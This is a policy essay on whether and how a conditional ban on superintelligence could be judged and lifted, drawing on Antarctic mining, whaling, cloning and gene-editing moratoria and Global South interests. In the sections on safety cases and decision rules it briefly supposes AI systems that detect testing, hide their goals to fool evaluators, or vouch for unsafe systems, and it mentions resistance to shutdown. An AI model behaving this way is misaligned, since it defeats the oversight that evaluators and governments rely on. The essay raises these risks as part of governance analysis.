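Governments spent six years negotiating rules for mining in Antarctica, and in June 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed it under strict controls. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, negotiators assumed that mining might be compatible with protecting the environment. Australia and France then refused to join. The convention could not take effect without every country that claims Antarctic territory, so their refusal stopped it.

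In October 1991 the same group of governments signed a ban instead. Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The protocol took effect on 14 January 1998.

Negotiators spent years working out how to allow mining in Antarctica, then dropped the idea within three years of finishing. This is encouraging for people who worry that talks about when to build superintelligence would leave no room to ask whether to build it. But nobody was mining in Antarctica, and either of the two governments that objected could block the convention alone. Opponents of superintelligence would have neither advantage in talks between Washington and Beijing.

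The mining ban does not expire in 2048, though many people think it does, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antarctic Treaty Members Reaffirm Commitment to Mining Ban* (2016) points out. Until then, changing it requires all the consultative parties, the countries with a vote on Antarctic affairs, to agree. From 2048 any one of them can ask for a review conference, but no review is automatic, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. Plan A's title could mislead people about 2040 in the same way.

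The ban would be hard to remove even at a review conference. An amendment would need the support of three-quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991, and all 26 would have to ratify it. Article 25, which Japan's environment ministry reprints in *The Antarctic Treaty*, also keeps the ban in place unless binding rules are in force for deciding whether any mining is acceptable, and on what conditions.

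The United States insisted that the protocol include a right to withdraw. If a conference adopts an amendment and it has not taken effect within three years, any party may leave on two years' notice. A country that wanted to mine could therefore be free to do so in about 2053, but only if most of the other parties had first agreed to an amendment.

### Cloned and edited babies

On 8 March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". It is not binding and has no expiry date or provision for review.

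Hardly any governments wanted cloned babies, but the vote split over cloning embryos for medical research. Britain had made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, yet it voted against the declaration for this reason, and its scientists went on cloning embryos under licence. More than twenty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. This fits Ord's view that a shared moral belief can restrain researchers without inspectors, but the declaration probably added little to a belief that most governments already held.

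Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants will inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence sets almost the same two conditions.

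Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored them. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Outsiders learned of the project only when a journalist found the trial documents and He Jiankui went public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

In 2019 Berg, who had led the 1974 appeal, joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself, following public notice and debate. Governments never adopted it. By late 2025 start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing, so the restraint on creating edited babies may soon face its first serious commercial test.

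### Who can lift the ban

The table compares the six cases.

| Ban | If nobody acts | Who can end it | Commercial stake at the start | Are breaches easy to see? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Continues, but voluntary | The scientists themselves | Small | No | Ended after seven months, with safeguards |
| Whaling, 1982 | Continues | Three-quarters of votes cast | Moderate and shrinking | Mostly | In force, with opt-outs |
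| Virus research funding, 2014 | Continues | The US government | Small | Yes, for public grants | Ended after three years, with a review procedure |
| Antarctic mining, 1991 | Continues | All consultative parties; a different procedure from 2048 | None yet | Yes | In force, no mines |
| Human cloning, 2005 | Continues, but not binding | Each country for itself | Small | No | No confirmed cloned baby |
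| Germline editing, 2015 | Continues, but not binding | Each country for itself | Small, now growing | No | At least one breach |

All six bans were set to continue unless someone acted, so that default can't explain why two ended quickly and others did not. How many people or governments had to agree explains it better. Berg's colleagues could end their pause at a conference, and one government could end the funding freeze, but ending the whaling ban requires the agreement of three-quarters of a divided commission.

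Bans that lapse unless renewed help show what difference the default outcome makes, and the whaling treaty contains one. Under the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* (1989), a separate ban on whaling in the Indian Ocean was to last until 24 October 1992 "unless the Commission decides otherwise". The Commission replaced the expiry date with a review in 2002. At that review, it kept the ban and did not discuss when to review it again.

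In the United States, Congress has used a clause in its yearly spending laws since December 2015 to stop regulators from considering trials of edited embryos. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, but the full committee put it back within weeks.

A ban that needs renewal can last as long as its supporters have the votes. The default outcome matters when neither side has enough votes. If the whaling moratorium had needed renewal in June 2006, it would probably have ended, because its supporters could not win even a simple majority at that meeting. This isn't certain, since governments would have campaigned harder if the ban had depended on the result. But it is the clearest case here in which the outcome depended on the ban's wording after opinion had split.

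This should reassure people who fear that a conditional ban on superintelligence would soon give way, and worry those who share Bostrom's fear. MIRI's draft treaty would make a ban even harder to lift than the whaling convention does, because the United States and China would both have to agree. If whaling is any guide, one of them could keep refusing long after most scientists thought the condition for lifting the ban was met. The drafters could reduce that risk by stating the condition more precisely than the whaling commission, which promised only to "consider" other limits. They could also copy the Antarctic rule that a ban ends only when binding rules for deciding what to allow are ready to replace it.

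Whaling also suggests that scientific agreement alone may not be enough to lift a moratorium. In the early 1990s the Commission had a method that its scientists unanimously supported, but many voters in Britain, Australia and the United States opposed all whaling. Public buy-in could easily be the harder to meet of the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence.

### Money, visibility and substitutes

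The bans that lasted required people to give up little. No one was mining in Antarctica, there was no market in cloned babies, and whaling was already in decline. A ban on superintelligence would probably require AI companies to give up much more. Meta alone planned to spend at least $115 billion on AI in 2026.

Substitutes helped too. Vegetable oils and petroleum had replaced whale oil, and companies could mine elsewhere. From 2007 scientists could turn ordinary human skin cells into stem cells, which removed much of the medical reason for cloning embryos. Aguirre's Tool AI is meant to substitute for superintelligence, but a company that expects superintelligence to be far more profitable will not see Tool AI as an equal replacement.

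Whether a moratorium holds seems to depend less than one might expect on how visible violations are. The ban on mining in Antarctica has held, and a mine there would be hard to hide because the Antarctic Treaty lets inspectors go anywhere. But as far as anyone knows, no laboratory has cloned a baby either, though one could have done so in secret, and Norway hunts whales openly. Exposure deters only people who have something to lose from it. The United States gave whaling countries something to lose by passing laws that let it ban imports of their fish and cut their fishing quotas in American waters.

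### How far the comparison goes

Six cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since low stakes and good substitutes tend to occur in the same bans. The cases are also hand-picked, and people are more likely to remember a moratorium that lasted than one that everybody ignored.

Longer lists have the same problem. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) names about ten valuable areas of technology and research that people seem to have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. The list is informal and partly guesswork. It is good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but it can't be used to estimate how often restraint works, because it leaves out failed attempts. It also includes restraint that may have been a mistake. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines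 for about three decades, while strep A killed roughly 500,000 people a year.

*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of 224 earlier studies of treaties in general. Treaties on trade and finance usually worked, most others did not, and enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help. Few of those treaties restrained a technology, but the result suggests that even a well-worded review clause may not work without penalties to enforce it.

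AI also spreads more easily than whaling. A whaling fleet needs ships, crews and ports, whereas somebody who steals a trained model can copy it to another country in hours and run it wherever there are enough chips. Whale populations could recover even though three countries went on hunting, because recovery depended on the total number killed, but a ban on superintelligence that stopped 82 per cent of attempts would have failed if one of the rest produced a system that nobody could control.

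## Who could decide that the conditions for going ahead are met?

The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for going ahead, broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in, but does not specify who would judge whether either has been met. In the whaling commission's decades-long dispute over its moratorium, by contrast, everyone knew whose votes could end it. Whoever judges the Statement's conditions could have more influence over when superintelligence arrives than the people who drafted them.

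### What would count as scientific consensus?

Surveys are one way to find out whether scientists agree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. When asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of about 16 per cent. When the question mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

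Suppose a treaty had defined consensus as a median risk estimate below 10 per cent. Researchers' estimates in 2023 would have met that test on the first wording and just missed it on the second. If the treaty had instead required nine in ten experts to give estimates below 10 per cent, they would have missed it by a wide margin on any wording. The median is a poor measure of consensus, since it can be below 10 per cent even when almost half of the experts give higher estimates, but a government in a hurry might well propose it.

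The survey questions were about AI in general, not about a particular system whose builders had offered evidence that it was safe. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited replied, and they did so before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026.

Researchers can also favour going ahead without agreeing that it is safe. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 70 per cent opposed a halt to research towards human-level AI that would last until such AI could be fully controlled. A treaty would therefore have to require scientists to say whether superintelligence is safe, not whether they want to continue.

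A vote of experts would also need a rule for who counts as an expert. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. Someone can be a leading expert on image recognition without having thought much about this. But if only specialists in AI risk could vote, most voters would be people who chose the field because they were worried.

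The International AI Safety Report assesses the evidence without tallying expert opinion. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries nominate advisers. In the first full edition, published in January 2025, the writers reported that some experts considered a loss of control implausible while others considered it likely. The writers decide the final text, whereas in the UN's climate panel governments approve the main summary line by line. Line-by-line approval is slow, but it makes the findings harder for governments to disown. Neither arrangement has faced the pressure that would come with the power to end a ban.

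Governments could also choose a more concrete milestone. Larsen lists several that might end a halt under Plan S, including progress on alignment, working lie detectors for AI and enhanced human intelligence. Inspectors could test a lie detector more easily than measure a consensus, but a superintelligence that passed a lie-detector test might still be dangerous for some other reason.

### Safety cases

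A judge could instead examine one proposed system. In industries such as nuclear power, operators have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four arguments that an AI developer could make:

- The system is too weak to cause a catastrophe.
- Safeguards would stop it from causing one.
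- It would behave well even though it could do great harm.
- A trustworthy AI adviser vouches for it.

The case for going ahead would rest on trust in the superintelligence itself or in another AI, because a superintelligence would be powerful enough to do serious harm and even Plan A's safeguards could not contain it.

Testing alone is a slow way to establish trust. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 times. Showing that it fails less than once in a million times would take about three million such tests. Even those would be weak evidence if the system could tell it was being tested.

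The operator usually writes the safety case, and this practice has gone badly wrong before. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the safety case by BAE Systems had missed serious dangers and that the independent adviser had supported it without checking it properly. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years.

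### Judges with a stake in the answer

AI companies have a much larger financial interest in a favourable verdict. According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the twelve leading companies had set thresholds at which a model would require extra caution, then moved them as competition increased. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) adds that these thresholds share no common benchmark. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell which company's limits are stricter.

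Some people at the companies openly acknowledge the danger. Common Dreams quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and says nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks says senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. These warnings are more credible because they go against the speakers' financial interest. They also show that people will keep working at a company whose product they think might kill everyone, so a developer's willingness to build a system is very weak evidence that it is safe.

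Americans would rather trust independent experts on AI safeguards than the government or the industry, according to a survey cited in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026). But an expert who needs a company's permission to study its models is not fully independent. A treaty body could reduce this problem by appointing and paying the experts itself, guaranteeing them access to the models, and barring them from owning shares in AI companies.

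Other possible judges have interests too. A safety researcher's grants may depend on the problem remaining unsolved, and a government may want the military power that superintelligence would bring. In Plan A's story, people rely heavily on AIs to say when it is safe to proceed, and an AI with the wrong goals could have its own reasons for saying yes.

Even an impartial panel could not settle the whole question. Scientists might agree that the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, but whether that is "safe" depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, and scientists have no special authority to decide that.

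### What would count as public buy-in?

The poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement surveyed 2,000 US adults in late September and early October 2025. According to the institute's write-up, the 64 per cent combines people who wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable with people who wanted nobody to develop it at all. Only 5 per cent favoured the status quo.

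An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 also produced a figure of 64 per cent, but it asked 2,140 US adults a different question, whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 64 per cent answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "not fast enough". The share answering "too fast" was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans.

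People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop, and the number who want it to stop depends on how the question is worded. In a CBS News/YouGov poll that Hendrix also covers, 12 per cent wanted US companies to stop AI development. About a week later, 30 per cent told Quinnipiac University that companies should stop developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated". The pollsters used different samples and methods, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But many people probably find a halt easier to support when it has a condition for ending.

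These polls asked about AI that nobody had shown to be safe, so they did not measure buy-in as the Statement uses the term. To test the second condition, pollsters would have to wait until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, then ask whether it should be built. Today's opponents might then say yes. A treaty would need to specify the poll question, the share of support that counts as "strong", and how long that support must last.

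Companies would also spend heavily to win such a vote, perhaps with the help of very persuasive AI. Plan A would limit how persuasive AI is allowed to be, but Larsen acknowledges that nobody has worked out exactly where to draw the line between helping people learn and convincing them.

American opinion could not represent the world's in any case. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so 64 per cent of Americans are less than 3 per cent of humanity. Americans would share the danger with everyone else but would probably receive more than their share of the profits. People in other countries may judge the risk differently. Toby Ord's standard, the consent of at least half of humanity, would require asking them.

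### A citizens' assembly for the world

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually choose members by lottery, as courts choose jurors, and give them time to question experts before they decide.

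Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for it. For Landemore and Tang, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five companies each value a shared slowdown at 100 and racing at 60, and that the slowdown is worth nothing if any company leaves. If each company thinks each of the other four is 90 per cent likely to stay, the slowdown has a 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, chance of holding. It is then worth 66, so they all stay. If that likelihood drops to 85 per cent, the slowdown is worth only 52, so they all race.

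Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need verification and a witness they all believe. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government, but an assembly with no stake in any company might.

The stag hunt comparison fails if one government prefers winning the race to a shared slowdown, as President Trump seems to. That government will race even if it fully trusts its rival, so a credible witness would not change its decision.

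Landemore's earlier essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* explains how a worldwide process could work. Companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. People would then improve the results through online discussions with each other. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, ideally convened by the United Nations. In one smaller precedent, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality.

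A global assembly of 1,000 members drawn in proportion to population would have about 180 from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. China and the United States have the most advanced AI, but neither could control the assembly. In a random sample of that size, however, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a vote of 51 to 49 could easily go the other way with different members. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *ai and democratic publics* calls such bodies "lossy representations" of the public, a term from computing for copies that leave out some detail.

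Giving the result authority is a harder problem. Landemore accepts that governments would not have to obey it, and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which carries moral weight but is violated daily by many governments. She suggests that countries that refused to take part could lose access to chips and joint research. That threat is weak against the United States, which has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times.

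Governments have ignored assemblies that they set up themselves. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. The problem would be worse for a superintelligence assembly without binding power, because companies that wanted to build superintelligence would welcome its approval but could ignore its refusal.

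The other main worry is manipulation. It is easier to bribe or threaten 1,000 people than billions, and members from authoritarian countries might be afraid to contradict their governments. Whoever chose the expert witnesses could influence the verdict without breaking any rule. According to DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, AI companies kept control of the agenda in the consultations they have run so far and did not have to follow the public's advice.

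Using AI to summarise what people say would add another risk, because the models' values could skew the summaries. Landemore cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. She would correct for this by having people debate and revise the models' drafts, which would help if there were time.

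*What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that assemblies should judge what society values and how much risk to accept, which does not usually require them to diagnose technical faults. An assembly could therefore set a limit on risk before scientists estimate whether a proposed system meets it. That order would make it harder for anyone to adjust the limit to get the answer they wanted. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included a looser version of this pairing, in which regional citizens' panels would contribute to scientific reports.

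### Plan A's missing procedures

Plan A relies less on public consent than on agreement between the United States and China. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn objects that the plan doesn't describe how the two governments would reach agreement. 1a3orn points out that it covers in detail how they could destroy each other's data centres but hardly mentions how they would settle a dispute before it came to that.

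In Plan A's story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning after release. Such AI would undermine safety cases, which depend on studying a model before its release. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. In the story, countries generally ban whatever a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

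If countries' influence roughly matches their computing capacity, the United States would start with a majority by itself. On Plan A's projections, it would lose that majority by 2040, and smaller countries would then have the deciding vote. 1a3orn thinks the gap in the plan exists because any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

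Kokotajlo replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He argued that publishing all research and making data centres easy to destroy would improve on the present situation, even if governments then had to improvise case by case.

That may be true once the deal is in force, but 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure makes governments less likely to sign it. They would be giving a rival power over their economies without knowing how disputes would end. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles. With AI, the warning would come from experts who often disagree, and a government could misread it or use it as a pretext.

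Under Plan A, the ceiling on capability stays where it is if the two governments disagree. But new research methods seem to remain legal until governments agree to ban them, and a new method could make the ceiling hard to enforce. The plan would give much of the technical work to outside evaluators, but Friedman notes that they would not bring legal authority or procedures for settling disputes. Larsen says that designing a regulator that companies could not capture is still an unsolved problem.

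### Two ways to be wrong

Any decision rule can fail by letting somebody build an unsafe superintelligence or by keeping people from ever building a safe one.

The table compares five rules using invented numbers. Ten judges, who could be governments, vote once a year on whether to go ahead. Each is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others and of earlier votes. Under the rule that requires the consent of both major powers, only two judges vote. The expert panel acts as a single judge and is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

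| Rule | Chance of approving an unsafe system within ten years | Chance of still refusing a safe one after ten years | The same, if one voter always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (6 of 10) | 6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Supermajority (8 of 10) | 0.1% | Almost 0 | 0.3% |
| Unanimity (10 of 10) | Almost 0 | 32% | 100% |
| Consent of both major powers | 34% | Almost 0 | 100% |
| One expert panel | 40% | Almost 0 | 100% |

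Requiring both major powers to agree is less strict than it sounds, because only two voters have to make the same mistake. The chance of that is 4 per cent in any one year and 34 per cent over ten annual votes. A refusal lasts only until the next vote, whereas an approval may be impossible to reverse, so repeated votes favour whoever wants to go ahead. A longer gap between votes, or a rule requiring two approvals in a row, would reduce this advantage.

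The last column shows the difference between honest error and settled opposition. Judges who make random mistakes will eventually approve a safe system under almost any rule. But if one government refuses because it fears losing its position or wants a concession on trade, new evidence will not change its vote, and under unanimity or a two-power veto the ban becomes permanent.

The weakest assumption is that the judges make mistakes independently. They would probably all read the same test results, and a superintelligence that hid its goals could fool them all. If every judge made the same mistake, ten votes would be no better than one. Separate teams with different methods might add more protection than a higher voting threshold.

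How strict the rule should be depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A mistaken approval could kill about eight billion people, while a mistaken refusal would delay superintelligence by a year. If superintelligence would have prevented a tenth of the world's 62 million deaths that year, the mistaken approval would cause about 1,300 times as many deaths as the refusal. If it would have prevented all of them, the ratio would still be about 130. This comparison, which leaves out future generations, supports a rule that wrongly refuses many times for each time it wrongly approves. It doesn't support a rule that can never approve, because the harm from refusing adds up every year.

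A schedule with a strict enough approval rule amounts to a ban. Suppose a treaty planned for superintelligence in 2040, provided that all 193 members of the United Nations agreed it was safe. Even if each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimous agreement would be only 14 per cent, and it would be zero if one member were determined to refuse.

A lax rule for deciding when the conditions are met can make a prohibition ineffective. If a law forbade superintelligence until it was "proven safe" but let each developer certify its own proof, a company could go ahead as soon as it was willing to certify. The Statement's two conditions could become almost as lax if a government accepted a panel of company scientists as evidence of scientific consensus and one favourable national poll as evidence of public buy-in.

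As the table shows, under the two-power veto that MIRI's draft treaty would start with, the two powers could mistakenly agree to go ahead too early, or either one could refuse forever. A council of ten that needed eight votes, with no vetoes, would be much less vulnerable to both problems, but the United States and China would each have to accept that the other members could outvote it on a matter of survival.

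## What do Global South countries stand to gain or lose?

No matter who decides that superintelligence is safe, most of the people affected will live in countries that do not build frontier AI. High-income countries have 17 per cent of the world's population, according to World Bank data in allAfrica's *Ile Maurice*, and China has about the same share. Nearly two-thirds of humanity lives elsewhere, in countries whose interests in AI differ widely from one another.

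### Who has the computing power

A common estimate gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The Korea Times printed these figures without a source. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the bank MUFG, credits a similar split to the research group Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* credits Epoch AI's data on clusters of AI chips. The American and Chinese figures seem to come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counted the large machines its researchers could identify in March 2025.

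The estimate is therefore older than it looks, and the data behind it cover only about 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. We also can't tell from a machine's location who owns it or who can rent it.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a newer estimate, from October 2026, based on customs records. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else, including Europe and Japan. India has 1.6 per cent, according to a Hindi-language explainer by the news outlet ABP Live. Per person, the United States has about 200 times as much compute as India.

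Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Countries without advanced chips have to rent them. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, points out that the countries with the chips get priority access and can set the taxes.

### From India to Burundi

India has many of the people it would need to build advanced AI. It produces 7.6 per cent of the world's AI research papers, slightly more than the United States, according to ORF Middle East. But it loses most of its best researchers. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that of 411 elite researchers in 2025 who earned their first degree in India, only about 10 per cent still worked there.

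Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced investments of more than $67.5 billion in Indian AI and cloud infrastructure. Some experts quoted by ABP Live fear that India will only host foreign AI. *Computing for Power*, published by India's World, similarly describes exclusion as less of a danger than "participation on unequal terms".

A country can host an industry without controlling it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found that Vietnam hosts four of the supply chain activities it tracks, but Vietnamese companies are linked to only one. Swiss companies are linked to nine, though Switzerland hosts only one.

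Brazil is further from the frontier, but *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) concludes that Brazil and Mexico could afford to train a large, usable model on older chips such as Nvidia's A100 by training it for longer. MIRI's draft treaty would limit unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, equivalent to about 50 A100s. Brazil may therefore care more about how low a treaty sets its limits than about when superintelligence arrives.

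Kenya and Nigeria are regional centres with very little compute. Nvidia once estimated that all of Africa had about 80 of its AI chips, according to Computer Weekly's *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*. Cassava Technologies is now installing 12,000 across South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, but one frontier supercomputer can use 200,000. Electricity is another limit. Kenya's grid is fairly stable, but blackouts are a daily problem in much of West and Central Africa, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026).

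A small low-income state such as Burundi has more basic needs. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet (*The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, 2026), and more than 150 countries have no data centre suitable for advanced AI (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). Burundi will not build superintelligence in 2040 even if a treaty allows it, but its people would still face the risk that one built elsewhere kills everyone.

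### Six ways to be hit hardest

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues describe six kinds of harm from AI that does economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expected such AI within five to ten years and argue that it would hit countries with weak institutions and labour-dependent economies hardest.

Many developing countries have grown by selling cheap labour, first in factories and more recently online, and AI could take away that advantage. Suppose a call-centre worker costs $20 an hour in Ohio and $4 in Nairobi. Kenya's $16 advantage disappears if AI can do the job anywhere for $1 an hour. Companies could then bring the work home and automate it, and better robots could later let them automate factory work too. The profits would go mostly to the countries that own the AI, and poorer countries would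 have less to export and less bargaining power.

AI could also make wars more frequent and more destructive. Leaders who send machines instead of soldiers face less opposition at home. Autonomous drones would also let small groups carry out large attacks, and Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Rebel armies could get these weapons from foreign governments, which already supply drones to the sides they favour, as several have reportedly done in Sudan.

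Repression would become easier. AI agents could watch and censor dissidents around the clock, and an autocrat could use machines to fire on a crowd when soldiers might refuse. Wealthy autocracies could do this too, but Abungu and colleagues think citizens in many poorer countries have fewer defences, because courts are often corrupt, privacy laws are weak or missing, and civil society groups are short of money.

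A fourth danger is manipulation by AI that knows a great deal about its users and talks to them like a friend. The paper suggests that people in developing countries are more exposed because they trust AI more and have had less schooling. The evidence for this is thinner, since it comes partly from studies linking less education to belief in false information, and resisting a persuasive machine may take a different skill from recognizing false information.

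AI could also spread Western values at the expense of others. Companies train models mostly on text from the internet, where some cultures are heavily over-represented, and then adjust them using people's ratings or written principles. Developers can train a model further on local material, but Abungu and colleagues doubt that this changes the basic moral assumptions built into it.

Finally, AI with the wrong goals could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone. Poor countries are not obviously more likely to suffer this than rich ones. The paper argues that it would be especially unjust to people in poor countries, because they would die from a technology that others built and that had brought them few benefits.

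These are predictions, and some depend on how governments respond. They may not notice problems early. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) found that AI has become part of public infrastructure across the Global South in the past five years, but that very few independent audits of it have been publicly documented.

The first five harms do not require superintelligence. Under Plan A, AI would match the best human professionals about five years before superintelligence arrived, so Kenya could lose its call centres well before then. Americans in that scenario live on a dividend from AI's profits, but a Kenyan worker would get one only if the treaty included a way to share the money abroad. Delaying superintelligence protects against the sixth harm, but protecting against the others would require limits on much weaker AI or on how people use it.

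### What would poor countries lose by waiting?

Many of the benefits that poor countries want from AI don't require models more advanced than today's. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an AI assistant to check their decisions made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries, though, so the effect on health is less certain.

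In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), Martín De Simone and colleagues tested an after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary students used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. After six weeks, the students scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than students who had not been offered a place. The researchers equate this to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, though the gain may fade.

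The evidence on business is more mixed. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser on their phones. The adviser had no effect on average, because stronger businesses did better and weaker ones did worse.

A ban on superintelligence need not delay any of this if people can keep using existing models. But a treaty that closed chip factories or sharply restricted data centres could make those models more expensive, and the poorest users would be the first to stop using them.

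Superintelligence might produce medicines that nobody can develop today. But malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, even though bed nets, effective drugs and two vaccines already exist. Health services often lack the money and staff to deliver them. A superintelligence might invent a vaccine so cheap and durable that these shortages mattered less, but AI at the level of top human experts might be able to do that too.

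How a delay would affect a country's growth depends on who would receive the gains from superintelligence. Suppose a country's economy would grow by 4 per cent a year without superintelligence. The table shows how a ten-year delay would change its income at the end of that time, under three invented assumptions about growth with superintelligence.

| Growth with superintelligence | Effect of a ten-year delay on income in year ten |
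|---|---|
| 8% a year, because the gains reach everyone | 31% lower |
| 5% a year, because most gains stay abroad | 9% lower |
| 2% a year, because export industries close | 21% higher |

Bostrom's argument that the worst off gain most from an early launch assumes an outcome like the one in the first row. Many critics in the Global South expect the second or third.

### The technological cage

Some people fear that the first country to control a superintelligence would keep every other country from building one. It could cut off their supply of chips, sabotage their laboratories or threaten force, perhaps while offering them money and medicine in exchange for cooperation. The other countries would be able to use the technology the leading country gave them, but never to catch up.

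The fear of a monopoly on superintelligence has a precedent in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign and built its own bomb. A monopoly on superintelligence would matter more, because countries without nuclear weapons can still develop other technologies, but those without superintelligence might be unable to compete in any.

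This argument holds only if researchers solve alignment, since a superintelligence that obeyed nobody would not protect its owner's monopoly. The leader would also have to choose to hold others back. If both happen, poor countries could lose even from a superintelligence that works as its builders intended.

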